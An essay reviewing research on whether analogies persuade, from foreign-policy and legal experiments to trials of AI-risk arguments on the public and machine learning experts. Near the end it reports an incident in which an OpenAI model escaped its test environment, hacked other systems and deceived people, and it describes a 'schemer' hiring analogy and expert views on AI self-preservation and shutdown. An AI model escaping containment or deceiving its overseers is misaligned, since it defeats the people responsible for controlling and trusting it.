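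Two analogies had no detectable effect. In both cases, the president decided on a limited strike against Iran's nuclear facilities and used an analogy, to either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War, to explain why he had ruled out overthrowing the government. Blair and colleagues think these analogies failed because they counted against the option the president had rejected but did not support the one he chose. Participants may well have become warier of overthrowing the government, but the main question covered only the president's strategy, so it would not have detected that change. Similarly, a comparison with the nuclear arms race might convince people that an AI race is dangerous without convincing them that a particular treaty would work.

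The third experiment is the most informative because it compared the analogy with other justifications. It used the Taiwan crisis again, with some participants reading that the president was relying on his gut and others that he was following the advice of experts at the Defense and State Departments. In both cases the message was that China had expansionist goals and that letting it take Taiwan would encourage further conquests. The Munich analogy had a larger effect than the appeal to the president's gut, but Blair and colleagues could not distinguish its effect from that of expert advice. So at least part of the 7.4 points probably reflects the benefit of giving any respectable reason.

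Other research has had mixed results. Blair and colleagues cite an experiment in which Barabas, Carter and Shan found that analogies increased support for policies, but think most of the earlier evidence points to weak effects or none. They cite in particular Barnes and Hicks, who studied the familiar comparison between a government's budget and a household's, and Blumenau and Lauderdale, who compared several types of political argument and found appeals to authority among the most persuasive. In Chile, a comparison between police brutality and repression under Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

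### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the control groups read. In the crime experiments that first found an effect, both groups read a metaphor, and the two metaphors may have pushed in opposite directions. If the beast metaphor made people 4 points keener on enforcement than a plain report would have, and the virus metaphor made them 4 points less keen, the groups would differ by 8 points. The meta-analyses compare a metaphor with a literal message, so they would record only 4. In the main comparison by Blair and colleagues, the control group read a decision with no justification at all, which makes it easier for an analogy to appear persuasive. Their figure of 7.4 points is therefore close to Sopory and Dillard's 5 or 6, but it measures a different comparison.

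The familiarity of the topic probably matters too. Steen and colleagues suggest that people rely on a metaphor only when they need it to understand the subject, and that most people already understand crime. But Sopory and Dillard found that metaphors persuaded best when, among other conditions, the subject was familiar. Both could be right if people need to know enough about a subject to see what the comparison implies, but not so much that they have already made up their minds. AI researchers would then be unlikely to learn much from an analogy about AI, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

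Novelty doesn't reliably make a metaphor more persuasive either. Sopory and Dillard also listed it among the conditions under which metaphors persuade best, but Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues, in *The Impact of Conventional and Novel Metaphors in News on Issue Viewpoint*, found that neither new nor conventional metaphors directly affected readers' views, though both had indirect effects through how readers perceived the text. It is also unclear whether an analogy is more persuasive when people are familiar with its source. Blair and colleagues expected an analogy to the well-known Vietnam War to persuade more people than one to the obscure war in the Philippines, but found only mixed support.

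The studies also measure different outcomes. The main question in the foreign policy experiments was whether the president had chosen the best strategy, which mixes judgements of the policy and the president. An analogy improved people's view of the president's qualities, such as his competence and intelligence, by 14.2 percentage points, and raised their belief that the policy would succeed by 7.8 points. Sopory and Dillard, by contrast, found that metaphors had almost no effect on how competent a speaker seemed. The difference in control groups probably also explains this, because a president who gives a reason looks more competent than one who gives none, while a literal argument can sound just as intelligent as a metaphorical one.

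Beliefs about the world may be easier to shift than opinions about what to do. In the meta-analysis of political messages, the effect was d = 0.29 on beliefs, such as how serious a threat is or who is to blame, and d = 0.10 on attitudes, such as support for a policy. Only 23 of the 91 experiments measured beliefs, so the larger figure is rather uncertain. P(doom) is such a belief, but people in these experiments were mostly reacting to a message they had just read, on a question they had no professional reason to study. Blair and colleagues expect their own results to hold for political elites, because earlier experiments on the public have tended to replicate with elites. It is less clear that the results would hold for AI researchers, who know the target of the analogy well.

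## Whether analogies follow positions, and whether arguments harden them

Participants in the experiments on the public are given an analogy and then asked for an opinion. Outside the laboratory, people often form the opinion first. A senator who already wants a war can search history for a case that supports it, and an AI researcher who already thinks the technology is safe can do the same with the history of engineering. If most analogies arise this way, an expert's favourite analogy shows what she believes but doesn't explain why she believes it.

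### Reminders that shouldn't matter

Some of the best evidence that an analogy can shape a position, and not just follow from it, involves comparisons that nobody argued for. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science undergraduates how to respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. The versions differed in details irrelevant to the answer. In one, refugees fled in boxcars and officials were briefed in Winston Churchill Hall, which hinted at the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, which hinted at Vietnam, since Rusk was the American Secretary of State for most of that war. Students who got the Second World War hints recommended a tougher response than those who got the Vietnam hints.

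These students had only just heard of the crisis and got the hints before they gave their advice, so they weren't looking for a comparison to justify a view they already held.

Gilovich also tested experts, asking 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Knowing a lot about football evidently didn't protect them. The groups were very small, though, and mentioning a star may make a player sound good without anyone reasoning by analogy.

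### Korea and the Vietnam decisions of 1965

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues in *Analogies at War* (1992) that analogies also shaped real decisions. He studied the decisions of 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's government began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and then sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. Khong lists six tasks that analogies help policymakers perform. The table applies them to the Korean War, the analogy he considers most influential.

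| Task | What Korea suggested about Vietnam |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | The communist North is attacking the South, as in 1950 |
| Assess the stakes | Communism will spread if the attack succeeds |
| Suggest a response | Send American forces |
| Predict whether it will work | It saved South Korea |
| Judge whether it is right | Defending the victim of an attack is right |
| Warn of dangers | China may join the war, as it did in Korea |

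Khong argues that Korea influenced how Johnson intervened, and didn't just give him and his advisers a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. His argument relies on the last row. The government had several ways to intervene, and some military leaders wanted much heavier bombing from the start, but Johnson chose a more gradual approach. A general determination to stop communism fits all of these options equally well, but the memory of Chinese troops entering Korea explains why he avoided the harshest ones. Khong also found that officials compared Vietnam to Korea in private, when they had no public to persuade.

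This argument is good but not conclusive. Advisers try to persuade each other in private too. Johnson also had reasons to fear China in 1965 that didn't depend on Korea, such as its border with North Vietnam and its first nuclear test the year before.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, attacked the analogy directly. He pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and that North Korea had openly invaded it, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency. He thought France's war in Vietnam, which it had lost in 1954, was a better guide. These differences were serious, but Johnson escalated anyway. Khong takes this as a sign of how strongly people hold on to an analogy once they have adopted it, though a sceptic would say the decision had never depended on the analogy.

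The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Robert Jervis had also thought that analogies influence statesmen, mostly for the worse. According to Blair and colleagues, May found that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. Jervis added that people remember how an event turned out but pay little attention to its causes, so they draw lessons that are too general. Blair and colleagues also cite research showing that reasoning from past cases is particularly common among foreign policy experts in the American national security bureaucracy. Officials especially favor events they lived and governed through. They might do so because their analogies come from memory, or because their own past is the easiest thing to talk about when they want to justify a decision.

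### Congress and the Gulf War

In January 1991, Congress had to decide whether to authorise a war against Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait. Supporters of the war could cite Munich as a warning against appeasing an aggressor, and opponents could cite Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, examined whether these analogies influenced members' decisions. They concluded that ideology and party determined those decisions, and that the analogies were mostly justifications after the fact.

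Presidents also seem to have used the Munich analogy selectively. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* notes that American leaders avoided the comparison when they saw a greater risk of war with the Soviet Union or China. Dwight Eisenhower, for example, did not invoke it when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. If presidents had relied only on resemblance, Hungary should have reminded them of Munich at least as much as Vietnam did. Almost anyone can also use the analogy. Blair and colleagues mention that Johnson used it to argue against conciliation in Vietnam, and that Vladimir Putin has used it to justify aggression against Ukraine.

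Taylor and Rourke's conclusion has a weakness, because ideology can itself come from an analogy. Suppose a senator turned against foreign wars because of Vietnam, then voted against the war in 1991 and cited Vietnam. A researcher analyzing that vote would attribute it to his ideology and conclude that the analogy had no influence, even though Vietnam had produced the ideology twenty years earlier.

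The decisions also differed, since members of Congress mainly had to vote for or against a war, while Johnson's advisers were choosing among several ways to fight one. Both findings could be right if party and ideology mostly determine whether people want to act, and analogies have more influence on how they want to act. In the AI debate, analogies might then have less influence on whether an expert is worried than on which safeguards she proposes.

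### A newspaper or a telephone

It's hard to tell from historical records whether a politician's analogy or decision came first. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, avoided this problem by asking people about two analogies before they had anything to decide.

Their participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who acted as judges in an invented libel case. Quest, a software company, was in financial trouble. Jack Smith, an unhappy shareholder, posted a negative message about it on an electronic bulletin board for investors. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued Smith. The two sides disagreed about six points, including whether the message was well founded and whether it had caused the collapse. They also disagreed about which analogy suited the internet. Quest compared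 it to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, while Smith compared it to a telephone system, which is not.

Before hearing about the case, the students rated their agreement with similar claims, presented as unrelated questions, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the claims again. In the main analysis, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet 75% chose one of the top two confidence levels on a five-point scale.

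At first, the students mildly agreed with both analogies, with average ratings of about 1, whichever side they later took. Those who liked one analogy were slightly more likely to like the other (r = 0.28). Everyone had read the same arguments, but after the verdict, students who had decided for Quest favoured the newspaper analogy and rejected the telephone analogy, while those who had decided for Smith did the opposite. The correlation between the two ratings was now −0.65.

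The students' views on the other points shifted to fit their verdicts too. Holyoak and Simon combined the ratings into a single score, in which positive numbers favour Quest.

| Average support for Quest's position | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Students who decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Students who decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

The students may have reached a verdict first and then adjusted their opinions to defend it. To check, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to hold off on a verdict because another judge was about to rule on a related case. While they waited, these students stated which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. Their ratings had already shifted about as far as they ever would. Six of the 30, whom the main results leave out, later changed sides, so leaning toward a side wasn't the same as reaching a verdict. Still, writing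 down a leaning may have been enough to make the students want to be consistent with it.

Only one of the ten questions the students answered at the start predicted their verdicts. It asked whether the law should regulate communication over the internet, and it didn't mention either analogy. Students who later sided with Quest tended to agree that it should (1.96 on average), and those who sided with Smith tended to disagree (−1.09). Holyoak and Simon hadn't predicted this, but it happened again in a later experiment with 64 students. The students' view about policy came first, and their ratings of the analogies changed to match the side they took.

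In a smaller experiment, 19 students rated the claims, judged the case a week later, and after another week tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Quest remembered accurately, but those who had decided for Smith remembered their ratings as much more favorable to him than they were (an average of −1.32, when the actual average was −0.30). With so few students, the difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but it is a reason to be cautious when an expert recalls that a particular analogy changed her mind.

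*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports similar shifts in another complex legal case. The shifts stayed the same when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. Participants who switched sides also switched their assessments of the facts.

### How both directions can operate at once

Holyoak and Simon explain their results with a *constraint satisfaction* model, which represents claims as linked points in a network. Claims that fit together strengthen each other, and claims that conflict weaken each other. Because every link works in both directions, a student who starts out thinking that the internet resembles a newspaper becomes more inclined to rule for Quest, and one who starts out wanting to rule for Quest becomes more inclined to see the internet as a newspaper. Small changes spread through the network until it settles with one side's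 claims strong and the other side's weak.

To test this, Holyoak and Simon changed one part of the network and looked for effects elsewhere. They gave 64 students the Quest case, describing Smith either as an investor with a history of honest concern about companies or as an unscrupulous manipulator. Of the students who read that he was a manipulator, 78% ruled for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read that he was honest. Students in the manipulator group were also more likely to think that his message was unfounded and that it had caused the collapse. They leaned more towards the newspaper analogy as well, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The direct experimental evidence that people's view of an analogy shifts to match their verdict is therefore weaker than the correlations suggest.

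The same students then judged a second case, in which staff bonuses at an information company depended partly on whether the company was more like the local newspaper or the local telephone company. Holyoak and Simon varied which side used which analogy, so a student's general sympathy for companies or workers couldn't explain any link between the cases. Students who had preferred the newspaper analogy in the libel case tended to prefer it again (r = 0.45) and to rule for the side that used it. Their view of the analogy, which had shifted to fit their first verdict, now seemed to be influencing their second. Some of this link may reflect opinions about the internet that the students held before the first case. But the description of Smith, which the students had not chosen, also had an effect. Those who had read about the manipulator were slightly more sympathetic to the newspaper side's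 argument about who deserved credit for the company's profits, a question that had nothing to do with Smith.

Adjusting confidence in an analogy to fit a conclusion can be reasonable. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI resembles aviation in the ways that matter. She puts the chance of a safe outcome at 90% if it does and 50% if it doesn't, which makes 70% overall. Then separate evidence convinces her that AI will be safe. The analogy holds in 45 of every 70 safe outcomes, so she should raise her confidence in it from 50% to 64%. If the evidence had instead convinced her that AI will be unsafe, she should have lowered her confidence to 17%, because the analogy holds in only 5 of every 30 unsafe outcomes.

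She would be wrong to cite the improved analogy as a further reason to expect safety, because it improved only through evidence she has already counted. The students' reasoning is harder to defend. Smith's honesty has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, so it should not have changed their view of the analogy.

### The death penalty experiment

If people judge arguments by whether they fit a conclusion, hearing more arguments might push opponents further apart. Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) is the classic evidence that it does. They recruited 24 undergraduates who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was more convincing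 and better conducted. Lord and colleagues swapped the two studies' methods for some students, so the quality of the methods couldn't explain this. By the end, students on both sides said they held their original views more strongly.

That result would count as both entrenchment and polarisation if the students' reports were accurate. Lord and colleagues asked them how much their views had changed instead of comparing ratings from before and after. People are poor judges of such changes, as the memory results in the libel case suggest. The experiment also had no control group that read nothing and no groups that read only one of the studies, so it can't show what either study did on its own.

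Harsh ratings of an unwelcome study don't imply that it left readers' views unchanged or hardened them. The ratings may even be reasonable. A physicist who reads that something has travelled faster than light should suspect a faulty instrument, but she might still become very slightly less sure that nothing can.

### The search for backfire

In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more convinced that it did. This "backfire effect" soon became a popular explanation for why political arguments fail.

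Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tried corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised topics where backfire should be most likely. None of the corrections backfired, and people generally moved towards the facts, including those that were awkward for their own side.

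People accept a factual correction more easily than an argument about what to do, so Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), which tested views on policy, is closer to the AI debate. They ran three large experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and randomly assigned the information people received. They found no sign that evidence or arguments against people's views strengthened those views, even on the death penalty, the topic Lord and colleagues had used.

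Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* brings together a series of such experiments. He argues that people on both sides of an issue move in the direction of the information they receive, by roughly equal and usually small amounts. If supporters and opponents of a policy both become more favourable by the same small amount after reading an argument for it, the gap between them stays the same, and someone who sees only the gap may conclude that the argument had no effect.

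These experiments are good evidence that ordinary arguments rarely harden the average reader's views, but weaker evidence about public disputes. A researcher who has defended a position in front of colleagues for years may lose standing by changing her mind, a risk that someone answering a survey alone doesn't face. A few people could also have moved away from the argument's position without it showing in the averages.

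### Moving less than others

Even when evidence doesn't backfire, people can differ in how far it moves them. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right…*, tested whether political views predict such differences. The team included researchers who had publicly disagreed about the answer. Some expected conservatives to be more rigid, some expected no difference between left and right, and some expected people at both extremes to be the most rigid. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research but could all agree on only one, how far people update their beliefs in response to evidence.

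They then ran two studies with 6,181 Americans in total, using political claims such as "The U.S. economy performs better under Democratic presidents than under Republican presidents". To make the test fair, they paired claims that favoured the left with claims that favoured the right, and attributed the evidence to sources that both sides trusted about equally.

Conservatives updated only slightly less than liberals (d of about 0.05). At that size, about 52% of conservatives would update less than the average liberal. People with more extreme views also updated less, but this link was weak too, and less consistent in the first study than in the second. Bowes and colleagues conclude that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and belief updating are probably unwarranted. An expert with an extreme P(doom) might similarly be a little harder to persuade than a moderate one, but these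 results don't suggest that she would be impossible to persuade.

Figurative language can make a message less persuasive. In two experiments with about 400 people each, Boeynaems, Burgers and Konijn (2021), in *When figurative frames decrease political persuasion*, gave voters anti-immigration statements with or without metaphor and exaggeration. Voters overall found the figurative versions more intense and emotive, and less persuasive. For supporters of right-wing populist parties, the wording made no difference. Boeynaems and colleagues call the loss of persuasion a boomerang effect, but a voter who finds the figurative version less convincing than the plain one hasn't necessarily become more favourable to immigration.

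### An analogy to the dictatorship in Chile

The Chilean experiment in *Framing Police Violence* (Thaler, Mueller and Mosinger, 2023) comes closest to the question of whether analogies entrench views. Blair and colleagues report that comparing the police with Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship won support for reform only from people already inclined to give it, such as those on the left. According to a GRIT Talks lecture on the research, the comparison can raise support even a year after protests have died down, but activists need to target it carefully.

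The result makes sense because Chileans still disagree about Pinochet. Someone who hated his rule will see the comparison as condemning the police, but someone who thinks he saved the country from chaos may accept every parallel and still see no reason for reform. Analogies to Munich don't have this problem in the United States, since hardly any American thinks giving in to Hitler was a good idea. An AI analogy may divide its audience in the same way if people disagree about what AI is being compared to, for instance about whether nuclear power was a triumph or a mistake.

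The table shows how an analogy can widen a disagreement without lowering anyone's support for the proposed reform. The numbers are invented ratings of that support on a seven-point scale.

| | People inclined to favour reform | People inclined to oppose it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the analogy | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both groups move equally | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Only those in favour move | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
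| Opponents backfire | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The Chilean result resembles the third row. It would count as polarisation, and also as entrenchment among those who already favoured reform.

Subgroup results are less certain, however, because each group is smaller than the whole sample. If an analogy's estimated effect is 0.3 points in one group and 0.15 in the other, and only the first is statistically significant, a researcher may report an effect only in the first group, even though the true effects might be equal. The Chilean finding also doesn't fit well with Coppock's finding of parallel movement, or with the foreign policy experiments, in which historical analogies persuaded both Democrats and Republicans.

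### Entrenchment among experts

The large experiments give little reason to expect an analogy to entrench views by driving opponents further into opposition. An analogy can also entrench views by mostly strengthening those of people who already agree, as in the Chilean study. The libel case provides some evidence of a third kind of entrenchment, in which people become surer of a view without learning anything new. Students who had stated a leaning while waiting for the other judge rated their confidence at 3.36 out of 5 on average. When they learned that no ruling was coming and gave a verdict, their confidence rose to 3.91, with no new information about the case. That average leaves out the six students who changed sides, so it overstates how much confidence grew in the group as a whole.

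The experiments on backfire mostly measured which way opinions moved, so they could easily have missed growing confidence of this kind.

Few of these studies involved experts. Gilovich's coaches and sportswriters judged their own subject, but they reacted to a passing comparison that nobody argued for or against. Khong's officials and Taylor and Rourke's members of Congress were experienced and made consequential decisions, but researchers could not randomly assign them analogies. The participants in the libel-case study were students, and the experiments on backfire and rigidity mostly tested members of the public.

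It is unclear how expertise would change the results. Blair and colleagues note that poorly informed people may miss what an analogy implies, while well-informed people may reject it because they see how the two cases differ. Experts should be better at spotting such differences, but they also have more knowledge to draw on when defending a conclusion they already hold. For example, George Ball could list the differences between Korea and Vietnam, but his colleagues knew enough to answer him.

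## Trials of AI risk arguments on the public and on AI experts

Since 2022, a few researchers have shown people arguments about the dangers of AI and recorded their reactions. These trials are more relevant to the AI debate than experiments on crime or foreign policy, and some included people who work in machine learning. But most are small, and several are informal polls or pilot studies.

### Ten arguments and one about music

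AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls that the research group ran in 2024, with about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. Ten arguments were about existential risk. The eleventh, a control, was that AI might contribute a lot to music production, though AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

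In the main round of 500 people, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. Excluding the control, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to move either way, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate is weak.

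Some of the movement was probably noise. Participants who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, presumably because it's hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. Across the poll, the average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. A rise of 1.3 points is small compared with the differences caused by the answer format.

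The control argument ranked third from the top for being compelling but third from last at raising risk estimates. Participants may have meant that it was a good argument about music, in which case a high rating doesn't show that an argument changed anyone's mind about risk. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The clearest result concerned whether people saw counterarguments. At first AI Impacts listed them under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. It didn't randomly assign people to see them, so something else that changed between rounds may have contributed. The counterarguments also went unanswered. A reader suggested that future polls could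 follow each one with a reply, which might cancel the drop or might just turn it into a rise.

### How the analogies ranked

Only one of the ten arguments, the "second species" argument, is entirely an analogy. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives its steps as follows: humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities; another species with abilities superior to ours would come to dominate us in the same way; and AI will essentially be such a species, so it will dominate us.

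AI Impacts ranked the arguments by how much they raised estimates.

| Position | Argument | Use of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | People with more power may choose outcomes that others find catastrophic | None |
| | AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and spread access to them | None |
| | Events will move too fast for humans to control | None |
| Next three | AI will be a second species | Humans and other animals |
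| | Competent AI agents will pursue goals that conflict with ours | None |
| | Humans will hand decisions to more competent AI systems | None |
| Bottom five | Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work | A contrast with earlier technology |
| | AI will have large impacts, and large impacts bring large risks | None |
| | AI will intensify dangerous competition | A brief mention of nuclear weapons |
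| | AI will contribute to music (control) | None |
| | Experts think the risk is substantial (last) | None |

The second species argument ranked in the middle, below three arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control. But each argument had only about 45 readers. At the average rates, nine would move up and seven down, so two or three people answering differently could change the order. The ranking is therefore not good evidence that the analogy worked better or worse than a literal argument.

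The counterarguments contained more analogies than the arguments did. AI Impacts answers the second species argument by pointing out that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. Other replies compare AI to corporations, existing software and electricity production. These comparisons may have helped to lower estimates. But the lists also included literal objections, such as that AI might not develop bad goals at all, and AI Impacts removed the analogies and the literal objections together.

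The argument from expert opinion may have come last because it gave 5% as an example of the substantial credence experts put on human extinction. A participant who had started at 24% could reasonably conclude that experts were less worried than she was. One reader of the results suggested instead that participants first gave a higher number than they believed and then moved towards the 5%. On either explanation, the same argument could raise the estimate of someone who started at 1%.

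### The child who inherits a company

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson describes a pilot study in which 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, each received one of four short texts on AI risk. One text consisted mainly of an analogy adapted from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The reader imagines being eight years old, inheriting a company worth $1 trillion and having to hire someone to run it without help from a trusted adult. Some applicants are "saints" who care about the child's interests, some are "sycophants" who want approval and some are "schemers" who want control. The child can't tell them apart, because a schemer can behave well until after being hired. The child stands for the people training a superintelligent AI, the applicants for the possible AI models and the hiring process for training.

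Participants reported how the text affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI and their support for regulation. Wilson scored the answers from −1 (less concern or support) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Story about a gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Experts' views | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Analogy of the child | 1.36 | 1.60 |
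| Explanation of how AI pursues goals | 1.24 | 1.60 |

The differences in concern weren't statistically significant (p = 0.18), but the study had only 25 people per text. The gap between the story and the analogy is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5, and a study this small would miss a real effect of that size more often than not.

The finding that 79% of participants reported more concern is weaker support than it appears for Wilson's broader conclusion that three minutes of reading can reliably increase concern. The answer options included three degrees of more concern and only one of less. Nobody rated their concern before reading, and no comparison group read something unrelated. Participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed, as the students in the death penalty experiment did. Wilson also treats the effect size for concern (Cohen's f = 0.23) as a measure of the reading's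 impact, but it measures how much reported concern differed between the four texts, so it can't show whether reading them increased concern.

### Wording, victims and a real incident

A newer and much more careful trial changed the wording but kept the content the same. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages about either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots. Some people read an anthropomorphic version, which described AI as if it were human, saying for example that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 718 participants in these groups and another 97 who read warnings about catastrophic risks.

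The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence of no effect. With both kinds of technology combined, the results favoured no difference on twelve of thirteen outcomes, including loss of human control, and were inconclusive on the other.

People who read the warnings became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The warnings compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but they also contained pages of other claims, so these changes can't be attributed to the comparison specifically. The result on loss of control, the outcome closest to existential risk, was inconclusive even in this group.

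Of these trials, Hou and colleagues' comes closest to isolating the effect of a comparison, since calling a computation "thinking" implicitly compares a machine with a person. But the comparison was made only in single words, and they didn't test a worked-out one, such as that AI will treat us as we treat ants. In political messages, metaphorical words had much less effect than metaphorical concepts.

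Vivid detail seems to matter more than wording. Tabi Ward and her colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed an individual victim, and the other half used statistics to describe the same problems. All the stories increased concern about AI, but those about a victim increased it more. Participants also found the victim stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained the difference. That analysis is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories, not how vivid people found them.

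The most effective story, and the only hypothetical one among the main stories, was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Ward's team suggests that easily imagined analogies could help people understand more abstract risks. This is plausible, but the stories were examples of AI doing harm, so the study offers no direct evidence about analogies.

Real incidents may be more persuasive still. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which participants signalled their reactions while listening to a script. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment,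 hacked other systems and deceived people. Both liberals and conservatives found catastrophic risks more plausible.

The groups were small and the script had changed in other ways, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. After hearing about Hugging Face, participants drew their own analogies to *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script's mention of Hollywood probably helped, but the order fits what psychologists know about reminding. An example of a computer escaping its controllers brought to mind films about the same thing, and by then the audience already found the danger believable.

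A message can also change people's beliefs without motivating them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to choose repeatedly between 18 messages about AI, based on which would make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of six themes. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely might still sign a petition about her children's chatbot first. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that hearing about extinction does not seem to displace other worries.

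### Field's experts and their two views of AI

Field's trial has the best claim to have tested experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the 111 participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Before the reading, the experts' opinions fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who thought catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Those who expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

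| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three professions hardly differ on the statement about self-preservation drives, which is the closest to the analogy between AI and a species. They differ much more on whether people can switch AI off, which is a question about human control as much as about the nature of AI. The safety researchers' averages come from ten people or fewer, but this pattern is still a bit odd if the dispute is really about whether AI resembles a species.

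Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

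After reading one of the four passages, the experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes weren't statistically significant. The passages had similar effects, even though Aschenbrenner's is an urgent warning and the WIRED article doesn't mention existential risk. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and suggests that the experts may have been defensive.

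Some experts argued back. One objected to a passage for extrapolating a trend, and answered with an analogy to Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. By the same logic, the expert wrote, we would eventually build transistors smaller than the Planck length, a distance far too small for any physical device.

The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the experts resisted persuasion, however. The study was too small to tell.

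### How many experts a trial needs

Of Field's 111 experts, 87 reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using the conventional 5% threshold for significance. To compare two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect they can detect with that reliability is roughly

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*).

With 22 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.85 or larger. On the question of whether catastrophic risks are overstated, that is a full point on the five-point scale, so the average expert would have to move from "neutral" to "disagree" after reading a single passage. Hardly any messages in persuasion research have an effect that large.

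Suppose instead that an analogy has the average effect of a metaphor in a persuasive message, r = 0.07, or a *d* of 0.14. Turning the formula around gives

*n* = 2 × (2.8/0.14)² = 800 people per group.

A trial with four passages, like Field's, would need 3,200 experts. That is more than the 2,778 who took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, one of the largest of its kind.

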